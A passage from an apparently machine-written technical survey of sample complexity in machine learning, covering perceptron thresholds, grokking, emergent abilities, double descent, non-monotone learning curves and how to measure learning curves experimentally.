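The gap depends on the task. For the symmetric door, which ignores the sign of the weighted sum, the two thresholds are 1 and 1.566, and message passing does no better than guessing until 1.36. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on this rule. It learned the rule only approximately, from a considerably larger training set. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (Aubin, 2020) gives thresholds of about 1.54 and 1.99 for a network with two hidden units and ±1 weights.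 There is no gap for a perceptron if many of its weights are zero and the others follow a bell curve.

Nobody has closed the gap for the ±1 perceptron or proved that it has to exist. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that solve the perceptron problem outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5, and none is known to find the teacher between 1.249 and 1.493. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) compares perceptrons in such a hard range to cryptographic one-way functions, because computing the labels from the weights is easy but recovering the weights from the labels seems hard. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (November 2026) proved a limit for algorithms that process their data in sequence, but the theorem covers perceptrons that fit random labels, so it doesn't settle the case with a teacher.

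A related task, in which the output is the size of the weighted sum without its sign, gives a reason for caution. When the weights are drawn from a bell curve, message passing needs 1.128 examples per weight, although one per weight is enough in principle. Damian and colleagues note that algorithms based on lattice reduction, a technique from number theory, reach the lower threshold when there is no noise. Like Gaussian elimination, these algorithms use exact algebra and succeed where a method based on gradual improvement fails. However, they rely on the exact digits of the outputs, which yes-or-no labels don't provide.

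A small change to a simple learner can greatly affect how many examples it needs. Baldassi studied two rules for training a perceptron with ±1 weights. Both process each example once, keep a hidden counter behind each weight, and adjust the counters after a mistake. One of them also strengthens some counters at random when the answer was right by only a narrow margin. With that addition, the perceptron finds the teacher after a number of examples proportional to N·√(log N), where N is the number of weights. Without it, the perceptron did not appear to get close.

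### Architecture

The architecture of a deep network can change the exponent of its learning curve, even when the networks being compared are all trained by gradient descent on the same data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart compared transformers with convolutional networks on next-symbol prediction in the Random Hierarchy Model. The convolutional networks' loss fell faster as the training set grew.

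Because a convolutional network shares its weights across the input, it can recognise synonyms everywhere once it has learned them from nearby groups. To use more distant context, it can correlate the last symbol with the hidden symbols it has already reconstructed. These correlations are stronger than those between the last symbol and the raw input. A transformer does not have this built-in sharing between groups.

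The counting argument from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this advantage. In the example with 32 symbols and eight pairs for each, every further level of context takes 64 times as much data if the network relies on raw symbols, but should take only eight times as much if it can use the reconstructed ones. The third level would then need about 175,000 examples instead of 1.4 million, and the fourth 1.4 million instead of 89 million. Each level still removes the same share of the excess loss, so the exponent would double from 1/3 to 2/3. Hestness and colleagues, by contrast, found that better designs shift the curve without making it steeper. But the convolutional networks here match the way the data were made, and real text is not divided into groups of equal length.

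A network's design also affects how well it learns from small sets of ordinary data. Edelman and colleagues tested networks on 16 standard classification tasks with data in tables, where often only a few of the columns matter. When they reduced the training sets, wide networks usually did better than narrow ones. Starting each hidden unit with nonzero weights on only a few columns sometimes helped too, especially on the smallest sets. Some of these networks beat random forests, a method based on decision trees that is usually hard to beat on such data. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

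### A head start from other data

Earlier training can reduce the number of examples required by changing where gradient descent starts. Edelman and colleagues proved a simple version of this for the parity of k hidden bits among d inputs. If some hidden units start with s of those bits already picked out, the number of examples needed for one informative gradient step falls from about (d/k)^(k−1) to about (d/k)^(k−s−1). With two of four bits known, the exponent drops from 3 to 1. They proved that part of the network then approximates the parity, but not that the whole network goes on to learn it.

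Other data can supply such a start. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Abbe and colleagues that gradient descent needs only on the order of d examples to learn parity if it follows a curriculum and the data include inputs in which most bits are the same.

This works because the label is correlated with the hidden bits when the bits are not evenly random. If each of the 101 bits is −1 only 10% of the time, the label's covariance is 0.18 with each of the four hidden bits and zero with every other bit. With 200 such examples, the sampling error is about 0.04, so the hidden bits are easy to identify. When the learner moves on to evenly random bits, it only has to learn the right label for each of the 16 combinations of these four. Seeing all 16 takes 54 random examples on average, while an ordinary network that starts from scratch and uses each example once needs a million or more.

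Including the 200 earlier examples, the total is only about 250, so most of the saving comes from the choice of data rather than from having more of it. The saving also depends on what the two tasks share. If the new task used four different bits, the earlier examples would contain no information about them, and the network would again need about a million examples.

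## When do trained networks show sudden transitions, and when does the metric create them?

The number of examples a network needs can also depend on how long it trains. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete arithmetic tables. Some networks fitted all their training examples early, stayed near chance on new ones for a long time, and then answered almost all of them correctly. The researchers named this delayed improvement grokking.

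Most of their tables use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. The network receives each number from 0 to 96 as an unrelated symbol and must predict the symbol that completes an equation, so random guessing gives an error of about 99%. The addition table has 97², or 9,409, entries. A random subset forms the training set, and the rest form the test set.

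On division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data, one network fitted its roughly 4,700 examples within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do as well on the test set. This sudden improvement came as training continued on a fixed set of examples. The researchers also varied n by training networks on different shares of the table. Within a budget of 100,000 steps, networks needed a larger share to learn more complicated and less symmetrical operations. They never learned x³ + xy² + y, even from 95% of its table.

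Having less data also delays generalisation. *Grokking* includes a table of 14,400 products of permutations of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of this table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by five to eight. A run that needs slightly more steps than the training limit counts as a failure, so some of the sharpness in n comes from that limit, and raising it moves the threshold to a smaller n.

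In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) found a gentler dependence across 384 training set-ups with 30–97% of a table. The time to generalise was roughly proportional to the share of the table raised to the power −2.04, so networks generalised about four times as fast with twice the data. The fit leaves out 59 runs that had not generalised after 150,000 steps, which may make the dependence look weaker than it is. The smallest share, 30%, may also be too large to show the steep increase that other researchers found near the threshold.

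### The critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that below a critical dataset size, a network ends up memorising however long it trains.

They compare two ways to fit the same training set. Weight decay, a common part of training, penalises large weights, so it favours whichever solution gives confident correct answers with smaller weights. Memorising needs larger weights as n grows, because the network has to store every new example. A general rule already covers new examples, so its penalty does not depend on n. Suppose, in invented units, that the penalty is 1 per example for memorising and 1,500 in total for the rule. The rule then has the smaller penalty once the training set exceeds a critical size of 1,500 examples. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the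 same. Grokking occurs above the critical size because networks learn to memorise faster than they learn the rule.

Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their weights with those of networks that had learned the rule. To reach a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, while the networks that had learned the rule did not.

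They also tested the theory by shrinking the dataset. They trained transformers on all 12,769 entries of the addition table modulo 113, then continued training on only part of it. The networks kept the rule if this part was large enough, but if it was too small, their accuracy on the remaining entries fell to nearly zero. The change was sharp, and the dataset size at which it occurred hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Because these networks had already learned the rule, the drop cannot come from a failure to find it.

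Near the critical size, the two solutions may also coexist. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, or 12–16% of the table, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, in one case 83%. Many others stayed near such levels for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that longer training would have changed many of the final results.

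According to Varma and colleagues, the critical size is well below the smallest training set on which grokking had been demonstrated. Between the two sizes, the rule is the more efficient solution, but training takes too long to reach it. Similarly, the noisy ±1 perceptron can get stuck in a poor state even after perfect generalisation has become the favoured state.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also favours small weights. In all 14 relevant runs that Kataria tracked, the overall size of the weights shrank between memorising and generalising, to a median of 42% of its earlier value. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that the weights can also grow while a network groks. It also describes grokking below the critical size when an already trained model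 helps teach the network, so the threshold depends on the training method as well as the task.

Newer theories start from gradient descent. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that a network in the lazy regime needs a constant fraction of the addition table to learn modular addition. It attributes grokking to the network later leaving this regime and changing its features. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses how two-layer networks then learn useful features. Each hidden unit climbs towards a peak of a function determined by the training data. With enough data, these peaks correspond to waves of a single frequency, from which a network can build a general rule for modular addition. Otherwise, they correspond to features that don't generalise.

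For a table with M symbols, on the order of M·log(M) of the M² entries are enough to preserve the useful peaks. Ignoring constants, this is 4.7% of the table for M = 97 and 1.5% for M = 397, so the required share should fall as the table grows.

### The number of different tasks

Transformers can also memorise a list of tasks instead of learning a general method. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with a prediction problem in which each output is a weighted sum of eight inputs, plus noise. Each task is one set of eight weights. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from the same task in a row and predicts each output from the examples before it. It does this without adjusting its own weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

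The researchers pretrained the transformer on a fixed list of tasks, then tested it on new ones. The best method for the listed tasks is to average all of them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. This method does badly on new tasks. Ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the eight weights from the examples alone, works on any task. With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer behaved like the averaging method. With longer lists, its error on new tasks fell smoothly towards that of ridge regression.

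The threshold appears only when the amount of pretraining changes. More training sequences per task made the transformer less like ridge regression with lists of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, and more like it with lists of about 33,000 or more. The researchers infer that the smooth change in error would become sudden with unlimited sequences per task, but they are extrapolating from experiments that increased the number of sequences fourfold.

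The threshold was about 16,000 tasks when each task had 8 inputs, 33,000 with 16 inputs and 66,000 with 32. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change this. Weight decay lowered the threshold, favouring the general method as it does in grokking.

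This experiment varied the number of different tasks and kept n, the total number of training sequences, at 128 million in the main comparison, so it doesn't give an ordinary learning curve. The new tasks also come from a different source than the training tasks.

### Facts that are too rare to learn

Language models can fail to learn facts they have seen thousands of times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained models with 70 million weights on 32 billion tokens of web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each biography gave five facts, such as a birth date and an employer. The models recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10–25% of the text, and recall improved steadily once the share exceeded 30%. With 410 million weights and 1.28 million biographies, recall was near zero at a 30% share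 and about 80% at a 40% share.

Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after 16 times as much training, or about 3,000 exposures to each biography.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model having to divide its limited capacity between web text and biographies. Suppose the loss on web text is C + A·K^(−a), where K is the capacity used for it and A, C and a are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers this loss by about a·A·K^(−(a+1)), which shrinks as K grows. A unit used for biographies instead lowers the loss by an amount proportional to how often each fact appears. A small model therefore does best to use all its capacity for web text. Once a model is large enough, the next unit lowers the loss more if used for biographies. If all the facts are equally common, they become worth learning at the same model size.

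The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should therefore be proportional to its size raised to the power −(a+1). Gu and colleagues estimated from the loss on web text that a is 0.283, which predicts an exponent of −1.283. They measured −1.152, so a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

The theory also suggests that discarding some of the biographies can improve recall, because the others then appear more often. In one set of experiments, models with 410 million weights were trained on 1.28 million biographies, and recall was near zero when all of them were kept. Keeping a random quarter raised recall to 23.5%, close to the maximum of about 25% possible with that many biographies. Keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but with 62.5% it was near zero again.

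These models were limited by capacity, not data, and the horizontal axis is the share of biographies in the text. The result also depends on the facts being equally common. If their frequencies vary, total recall can rise gradually, as in Hutter's model of memorised items. Gu and colleagues therefore expect transitions to be less visible in mixed collections such as Wikipedia.

### Jumps made by scoring

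*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) describes tasks on which language models perform near chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all 20 of its tokens are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the score is p^20. In the invented example below, the share of wrong tokens follows a power law with exponent 0.5.

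| Training examples, n | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens right | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Answers entirely right | 0.004% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 60% | 82% |

Going from 250 to 1,000 examples halves the number of wrong tokens, but the score barely rises. A small test set can hide even that slight rise. On a 100-question test, a model that answers 1.2% of questions correctly will score zero about 31% of the time.

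Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose arithmetic accuracy seemed to jump with model size. When they counted wrong digits in the same answers instead, the improvement was smooth. Larger test sets showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. They compared models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to n.

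The all-or-nothing score may still matter to someone who needs the whole answer, even though its jump isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model. If one wrong digit makes a result useless, the learner in the table needs about 400,000 examples to be useful 82% of the time.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues later disputed that scoring explains every case. They trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion weights. On four tests, including the exam questions of MMLU, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam tests they examined further, the probability assigned to the right answer had the same turning point, even though it is a graded measure. But the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which is also graded, improved before that point, so the evidence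 is mixed. Performance also rose gradually after the turning point, which makes this more a delayed start than a jump.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that jumps remain on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, whichever metric is used. It also criticises a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the total improvement by a typical step between models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. This is too low to count as a jump, although the last step is 70 points.

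### Telling the cases apart

Changing the metric is the easiest test, because it can reuse the same outputs. A modular-arithmetic answer is a single token, so the p^20 effect cannot explain grokking. But a cut-off can still create a jump in a single-token answer. On a multiple-choice question, a model's probability for the right option may rise from 24% to 26% and change its answer from wrong to right. A graded measure such as test loss avoids this problem, and Gu and colleagues found that their jumps persisted in the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking whether a jump survives different prompts and different subsets of the test.

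Widely spaced measurements can make a gradual change look abrupt. Measuring the learner in the table only at 1,000 and 400,000 examples would show a jump from 1% to 82%. For the 410-million-weight models, Gu and colleagues measured shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so recall could have climbed gradually between 30% and 40%. They measured the smaller models every five percentage points, and the rise looked more gradual. Varma and colleagues used training-set sizes about 29 examples apart near the critical size, which locates a change much more precisely.

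An average can hide abrupt changes in individual runs, so it also helps to look at many runs separately. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers of each size on addition, varying only the random seed. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those in the training set. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally increased gradually, but the most common accuracy jumped. A researcher who trains only one model per size may therefore see a jump at a size that depends partly on the random seed.

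The same happened when Zhao and colleagues varied the data. They reset the last layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 random resets for each mixture. With 5% questions, nearly all runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into a failing cluster and a successful one. The split also appeared in the loss, so it is not just an effect of scoring. Above 20%, all runs scored around chance or better. No single share of questions marks the threshold for every run.

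A final test is whether the change sharpens as the problem grows. A jump made by scoring need not do so. If the loss per token is a·n^(−b), the probability of getting all L tokens right is, by the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues,

exp(−L·a·n^(−b)).

With b = 0.5, doubling the answer length quadruples the data needed to reach a given score. Raising the score from 10% to 90% takes about 480 times as much data at any length, so longer answers shift the curve to the right without making it sharper on a logarithmic axis. The test is not decisive by itself, because if the loss per token fell exponentially with n, longer answers would make the rise sharper relative to n, as additional features did for the conjunctions described earlier.

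Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to grokking in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). They trained the same kind of transformer on addition modulo each of 13 primes, using ten shares of each addition table and 50 random seeds per combination. They measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, instead of measuring test accuracy. Earlier work had linked this concentration to learning the rule. It rose over a narrower range of shares for larger primes.

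A statistic that physicists use to locate phase transitions gave curves that crossed at about 39% of the table, regardless of the prime. In a second, finer set of measurements with primes from 149 to 397, the curves crossed at about 42%. The largest variation between runs also kept growing with the prime, whereas it should level off if the change is smooth. Bi and colleagues compared their data with only one simple model of a smooth change, and could not determine whether the measure would jump at the transition or change continuously.

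A constant share of about 40% seems to conflict with Tian's M·log(M), which would more than halve the required share between the primes 149 and 397. However, Bi and colleagues kept the network size fixed and stopped training after 40,000 steps, while some of Varma and colleagues' much longer runs generalised from 12–16% of a table. The 40% may therefore describe what this network can learn in that time. To find out how the threshold grows without these limits, researchers would have to repeat the sweep with larger networks and far longer training.

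## Can more training data raise the test error?

For some common methods, test error rises with more training data over part of the learning curve. In peaking, also called sample-wise double descent, the error climbs to a maximum and then falls again. In dipping, it rises and never returns to its earlier low. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) traces the first observation of peaking to 1989, in a linear classifier. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Opper and colleagues developed the first theory of peaking, long before "double descent" became a popular name for the similar peak in plots of error against model size.

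### A peak where examples match weights

Linear regression shows peaking in its simplest form. Each example has d inputs, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The list of true weights is β, and the sum of their squares is ‖β‖². The learner picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training set. If several sets of weights fit equally well, it takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the same solution.

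Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact average test loss. With at least d + 2 examples, the excess over the floor of σ² is

σ²·d / (n − d − 1).

With at most d − 2 examples, it is

‖β‖²·(1 − n/d) + σ²·n / (d − n − 1).

The average is infinite at the three sizes in between. The table gives the excess error for d = 100 and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1, with and without a penalty on large weights.

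| Excess error | n = 50 | n = 90 | n = 110 | n = 200 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Best penalty (approximate) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1. The learner without a penalty needs 202 examples to beat that. With less noise, its error falls before it rises. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses 1,000 inputs and a noise variance of 0.01. By the formulas above, the excess error in this setting falls from 1 to 0.19 at 900 examples, rises to 1.1 at 990, and falls to 0.10 at 1,100.

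With fewer examples than weights, the learner fits every training answer exactly, including the noise. The first term of the second formula comes from the part of β that lies in directions the training inputs don't cover, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The second term comes from fitting the noise. Each new input covers one new direction, but when n is close to d, most of the input's length lies in directions that earlier inputs already cover. At n = 90, only about a tenth of its squared length is new. To fit the new answer while still fitting the earlier ones, the learner can change its weights only along the new direction, and the input has so little length there that the change has to be large. The 51st example therefore adds only 0.04 to the noise term, while the 91st adds 1.4.

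The infinite average is easiest to see with one input and one example. The learner estimates the weight by dividing the answer by the input, which also divides the noise by the input. Inputs very close to zero are rare, but they cause errors so large that the average is infinite. Once there are more examples than weights, the learner can no longer fit all the noise, and further examples average it out.

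Deep networks can have such a peak too, usually where they are just barely able to fit the training set.

### Removing the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that in the setting above, the best λ at every n is dσ²/‖β‖², which is 100 in the table. With that λ or any larger one, the average error never rises as n grows.

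For each of d directions, the proof uses a number g that measures how strongly the training inputs cover that direction. Without a penalty, every covered direction adds σ²/g to the error. Near n = d, a new example turns a g of zero into a small positive number, so σ²/g is large. With the best penalty, the excess error is the average of a sum of terms σ²/(g + λ), one for each direction. A direction with g = 0.01 adds 100 to the error without the penalty and less than 0.01 with it. A new example never lowers any g, so no term in the sum grows.

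Nakkiran and colleagues also removed peaks in the test error of convolutional networks by tuning the penalty. But they found a counterexample, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that depends on the input, where adding data raises the test error at some n even with the best λ.

Regularisation can even make test error rise with more data. Loog and Viering describe a learner that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads and starts by assuming that all probabilities are equally likely. Before any tosses, it predicts 50%, which happens to be exactly right, so more data can't improve its prediction. After one toss, it predicts either one third or two thirds. Its average test loss, measured as for language models, rises from 0.693 to 0.752 after one toss and 0.765 after two, then slowly falls back towards 0.693.

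### Errors that never recover

Suppose inputs lie on a line, and half are labeled "yes" and half "no". Every "no" input is at 0. Of the "yes" inputs, 90% are at 1 and 10% are at −99. The learner averages the training inputs of each class and gives a new input the label of the nearer average. This rule cuts the line at one point, and no single cut can separate the classes. The best cut, between 0 and 1, misclassifies only the "yes" inputs at −99, so its error is 5%.

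A small training set usually contains none of the distant inputs, so the learner finds the best cut. But if a training set has fewer than 100 "yes" examples, a single distant one makes the "yes" average negative. The learner then puts the cut on the wrong side of 0 and misclassifies every input at 1, which raises its error to 45%. With equal numbers of examples from each class, the average error is as follows.

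| Training examples, n | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 9% | 21% | 31% | 40% | 45% |

More data gives this learner a better estimate of the class averages, but the averages are the wrong thing to estimate. According to Viering and Loog, dipping requires both a model that cannot represent the target and a learner that optimises something other than the measure plotted on the learning curve. Allowing two cuts would remove the first condition, and choosing the cut with the fewest training errors would remove the second.

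The second condition is common because the share of wrong answers is hard to minimise directly, so most classifiers minimise a smoother substitute. Viering and Loog show a task with one input on which two standard linear classifiers, support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, dip. They also cite a construction by Ben-David and colleagues in which linear classifiers trained on such substitutes approach an error of 100%.

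### Learners that never get worse

Test error can rise with more data even when the learner minimises the same loss that the test uses. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) calls a learner monotone at n if one additional example does not increase its average error. As Loog and Viering recount, the paper constructs tasks on which empirical risk minimisation, with squared or absolute loss in both training and testing, gets worse at any chosen n and later recovers. These rises can occur at small or large n, so they don't depend on the number of weights. A monotone learner isn't necessarily a good one, however. A learner that only memorises labels, like the one in Hutter's model, never gets worse on average but has no PAC guarantee.

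In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no classifier could be monotone on every source and also approach the lowest possible error on every source. Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, disproved this by constructing a classifier that does both.

To approach the best error everywhere, a learner has to divide the inputs into ever smaller regions, but a division can raise the error. Suppose 5% of the labels in a region are "yes", and the learner predicts the majority of three training labels. Its average error is 5.65%. It then splits the region into equal halves, one with 10% "yes" labels and one with none, and uses three labels in each. "No" is still the best answer in both halves, but in the half with 10% "yes" labels, the three training labels have a "yes" majority 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% before the split.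 The average error rises to 6.12%, although the learner has twice as many examples.

Pestov's learner therefore splits a region only after a separate batch of examples has shown that the region's labels are mixed enough. It also keeps its old rule until it has enough data to switch to the new one safely.

*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) proposes the more practical method of keeping the old model unless a model trained on more data does better. Loog and Viering explain that the method compares the two models on held-out examples and requires a significant improvement. The method makes any classifier's error monotone with high probability, but it can slow learning. Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, showed that a high-probability guarantee need not worsen the rate at which excess error falls. In 2022 Olivier Bousquet and colleagues proved that every class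 with a PAC guarantee has a monotone learner. Loog and Viering list it as an open question whether such learners exist for regression with an unbounded penalty.

They also asked whether maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters under which the training data are most probable, is monotone when the model is correct. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, showed that it is for several families, including normal distributions with unknown mean and covariance. Variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found all the proofs. For a single normal variable with known mean and unknown variance, their formula gives an infinite excess loss with one or two examples, falling to 0.82 with three, 0.36 with four and 0.23 with five.

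### How often real curves misbehave

In Loog and Viering's experience, many practitioners dismiss such rises as artefacts of invented tasks. The Learning Curves Database 1.1 tests this on real data. To build it, Yan and colleagues used 800,000 processor hours to train 32 learners on 265 tabular datasets. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at a time.

They compared every pair of sizes to find non-monotone curves. They also looked for non-convex curves, in which the error at some n is significantly above the straight line between the errors at a smaller and a larger size. Convex curves have diminishing returns, so a plateau followed by a steep drop is non-convex even if the error never rises. Testing many pairs would produce false alarms, so they divided the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. A curve measured at 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, which lowers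 the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00004.

About 15% of the curves failed at least one of the two tests, both across all 265 datasets (15.4%) and in a curated subset of 72 (14.9%). With a slightly less strict correction, the proportion was 19%. The proportion varied greatly between learners.

| Learner, inputs not rescaled | Non-monotone | Non-convex | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
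| Random forest (decision trees) | 1.5% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Ridge classifier | 14.7% | 15.1% | 17.0% |
| Standard neural network | 21.1% | 21.9% | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 32.5% | 33.2% | 37.7% |
| SVM with sigmoid kernel | 48.3% | 37.7% | 58.5% |
| TabNet (deep network for tables) | 17.4% | 73.6% | 74.3% |

The last two learners produce roughly a third of the failures, but the failures are spread over almost all the datasets. Linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of linear regression, peaks where n is about equal to the number of inputs, as the theory predicts. The tests miss some of its peaks, because about 15% of the curated datasets have fewer than 16 inputs and the peak would come before the first measurement. Most of the sigmoid SVM's failures are dips. The nearest-average method from the example above also dips on some real datasets, which nobody had seen it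 do before. However, "dipping" in the database means only that the error at the largest n is higher than at some smaller n, and the error might fall again if n were larger still.

Many of the standard neural network's peaks come from the way the software splits the training data into small batches. At certain values of n, the last batch contains only one or a few examples, which disrupts training.

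Rescaling the inputs, a routine step before training, rarely helps. Across all datasets, the share of failures fell from 15.4% to 14.3% with one method and to 11.8% with another, partly because only the unscaled figure includes TabNet and three other newer learners. Rescaling every input to between 0 and 1 cut the ridge classifier's failures from 17.0% to 4.2%, perhaps because a fixed penalty has more effect when the inputs are small. The same rescaling raised the nearest-average method's failures from 8.3% to 21.9%.

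### Abrupt drops on real data

TabNet's curves fail mostly because the error drops abruptly, sometimes more than once. Yan and colleagues found similar drops in a few of the standard neural network's curves and know of no earlier examples on real datasets. Viering and Loog had already cited abrupt changes on real data, but in unsupervised learning, where examples have no labels.

These drops are weak evidence that the tasks themselves have a threshold. The standard network's drops disappeared when the researchers rescaled the inputs. TabNet's drops occur mainly at small n, and the researchers suspect that its default settings suit only large datasets. They did not tune any learner's settings, so we don't know how much of the misbehaviour would remain after tuning.

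### Consequences and the earlier database

People who extrapolate learning curves usually fit a formula that can only decrease. In the database, the typical squared error of such a fit was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones.

Model selection is less reliable when learning curves cross. Successive halving, a popular shortcut, trains all candidates on a little data, discards the worst, and repeats with more data. Yan and colleagues tried it on five learners whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do. It almost always picked the best learner or the runner-up in the first group, but less often in the second. Monotone curves can also cross, so this problem would remain even if more data never raised any learner's test error.

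Mohr and colleagues concluded from the first version of the database, which was from 2022 and had 20 learners, that "the large majority of learning curves is, largely, well-behaved". They compared only neighbouring training-set sizes, each 41% larger than the last, which misses slow rises. When Yan and colleagues applied their own tests to the old curves, 8.1% failed. The two conclusions differ mostly in emphasis, since 85% of curves also pass in the new version.

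Both databases cover tables of modest size. For 200 of the 265 datasets, every training set has fewer than 10,000 examples. Studies of large neural networks use far more data but measure the error at far fewer training-set sizes, so they could easily miss a narrow peak. Someone who measured the unpenalised regression above only at 50, 200 and 1,000 examples would see the excess error fall from 1.5 to 1.0 to 0.11.

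## How is sample complexity estimated from experiments?

Researchers usually have to estimate the sample complexity of a real task from a few dozen training runs. When even their largest training set is too small to reach the target error, as is often the case, they fit a function to the measured errors and extrapolate it.

### Measuring the curve

The experimenter has to fix the task, the learner, the measure of error and the target error before the first run, because sample complexity depends on all four. Training-set sizes should then grow by a constant factor, as in 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, so that they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. If training time is proportional to n, the four smaller runs together also take less time than the largest one. Steps this wide can miss a narrow peak or drop, so it helps to add sizes wherever the curve bends.

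Each training-set size n needs several runs, with different random subsets and seeds. Viering and Loog suggest drawing a fresh training set for each run and testing on all the remaining examples. Keeping the class proportions fixed reduces the scatter between runs. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) splits the variance between runs into a constant part, from random starting weights, and a part proportional to 1/n, from the choice of examples. Small training sets therefore need more runs for the same precision.

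The errors measured at the smallest and largest training sizes affect an extrapolation most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows this for a straight line fitted to the logarithms of n and of the error. With the five sizes above, the predicted log error at 1,024,000 examples is a weighted sum of the five measured log errors, with weights of −1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 from the smallest size to the largest. If the error measured at 16,000 examples is 5% too high in relative terms, the predicted error rises by 9%, compared with 1% for the same mistake at 4,000.

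The best training settings often depend on n, so Viering and Loog advise retuning them for every training set. If they are tuned only on the largest set, the error on small sets is too high and the curve looks steeper than it should. The experimenter must also check that the model is data-limited, especially on the largest training sets, by testing whether a larger network or longer training lowers the error.

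Finally, the test set must be large enough. If the true error is p and the test set has N independent examples, the measured error has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

A measured test error of 5% has a standard error of 0.69 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.22 points with 10,000. For small errors, the relative uncertainty is about one divided by the square root of the number of mistakes, so it is about 10% when the model makes 100 mistakes. Training 20 models on different subsets doesn't remove this uncertainty if they all share one test set. Inverting the curve to estimate n increases the relative uncertainty. For a power law with exponent 0.25 and no floor, if the measured error is off by 10%, the estimated n changes by 46%.

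### Choosing a function

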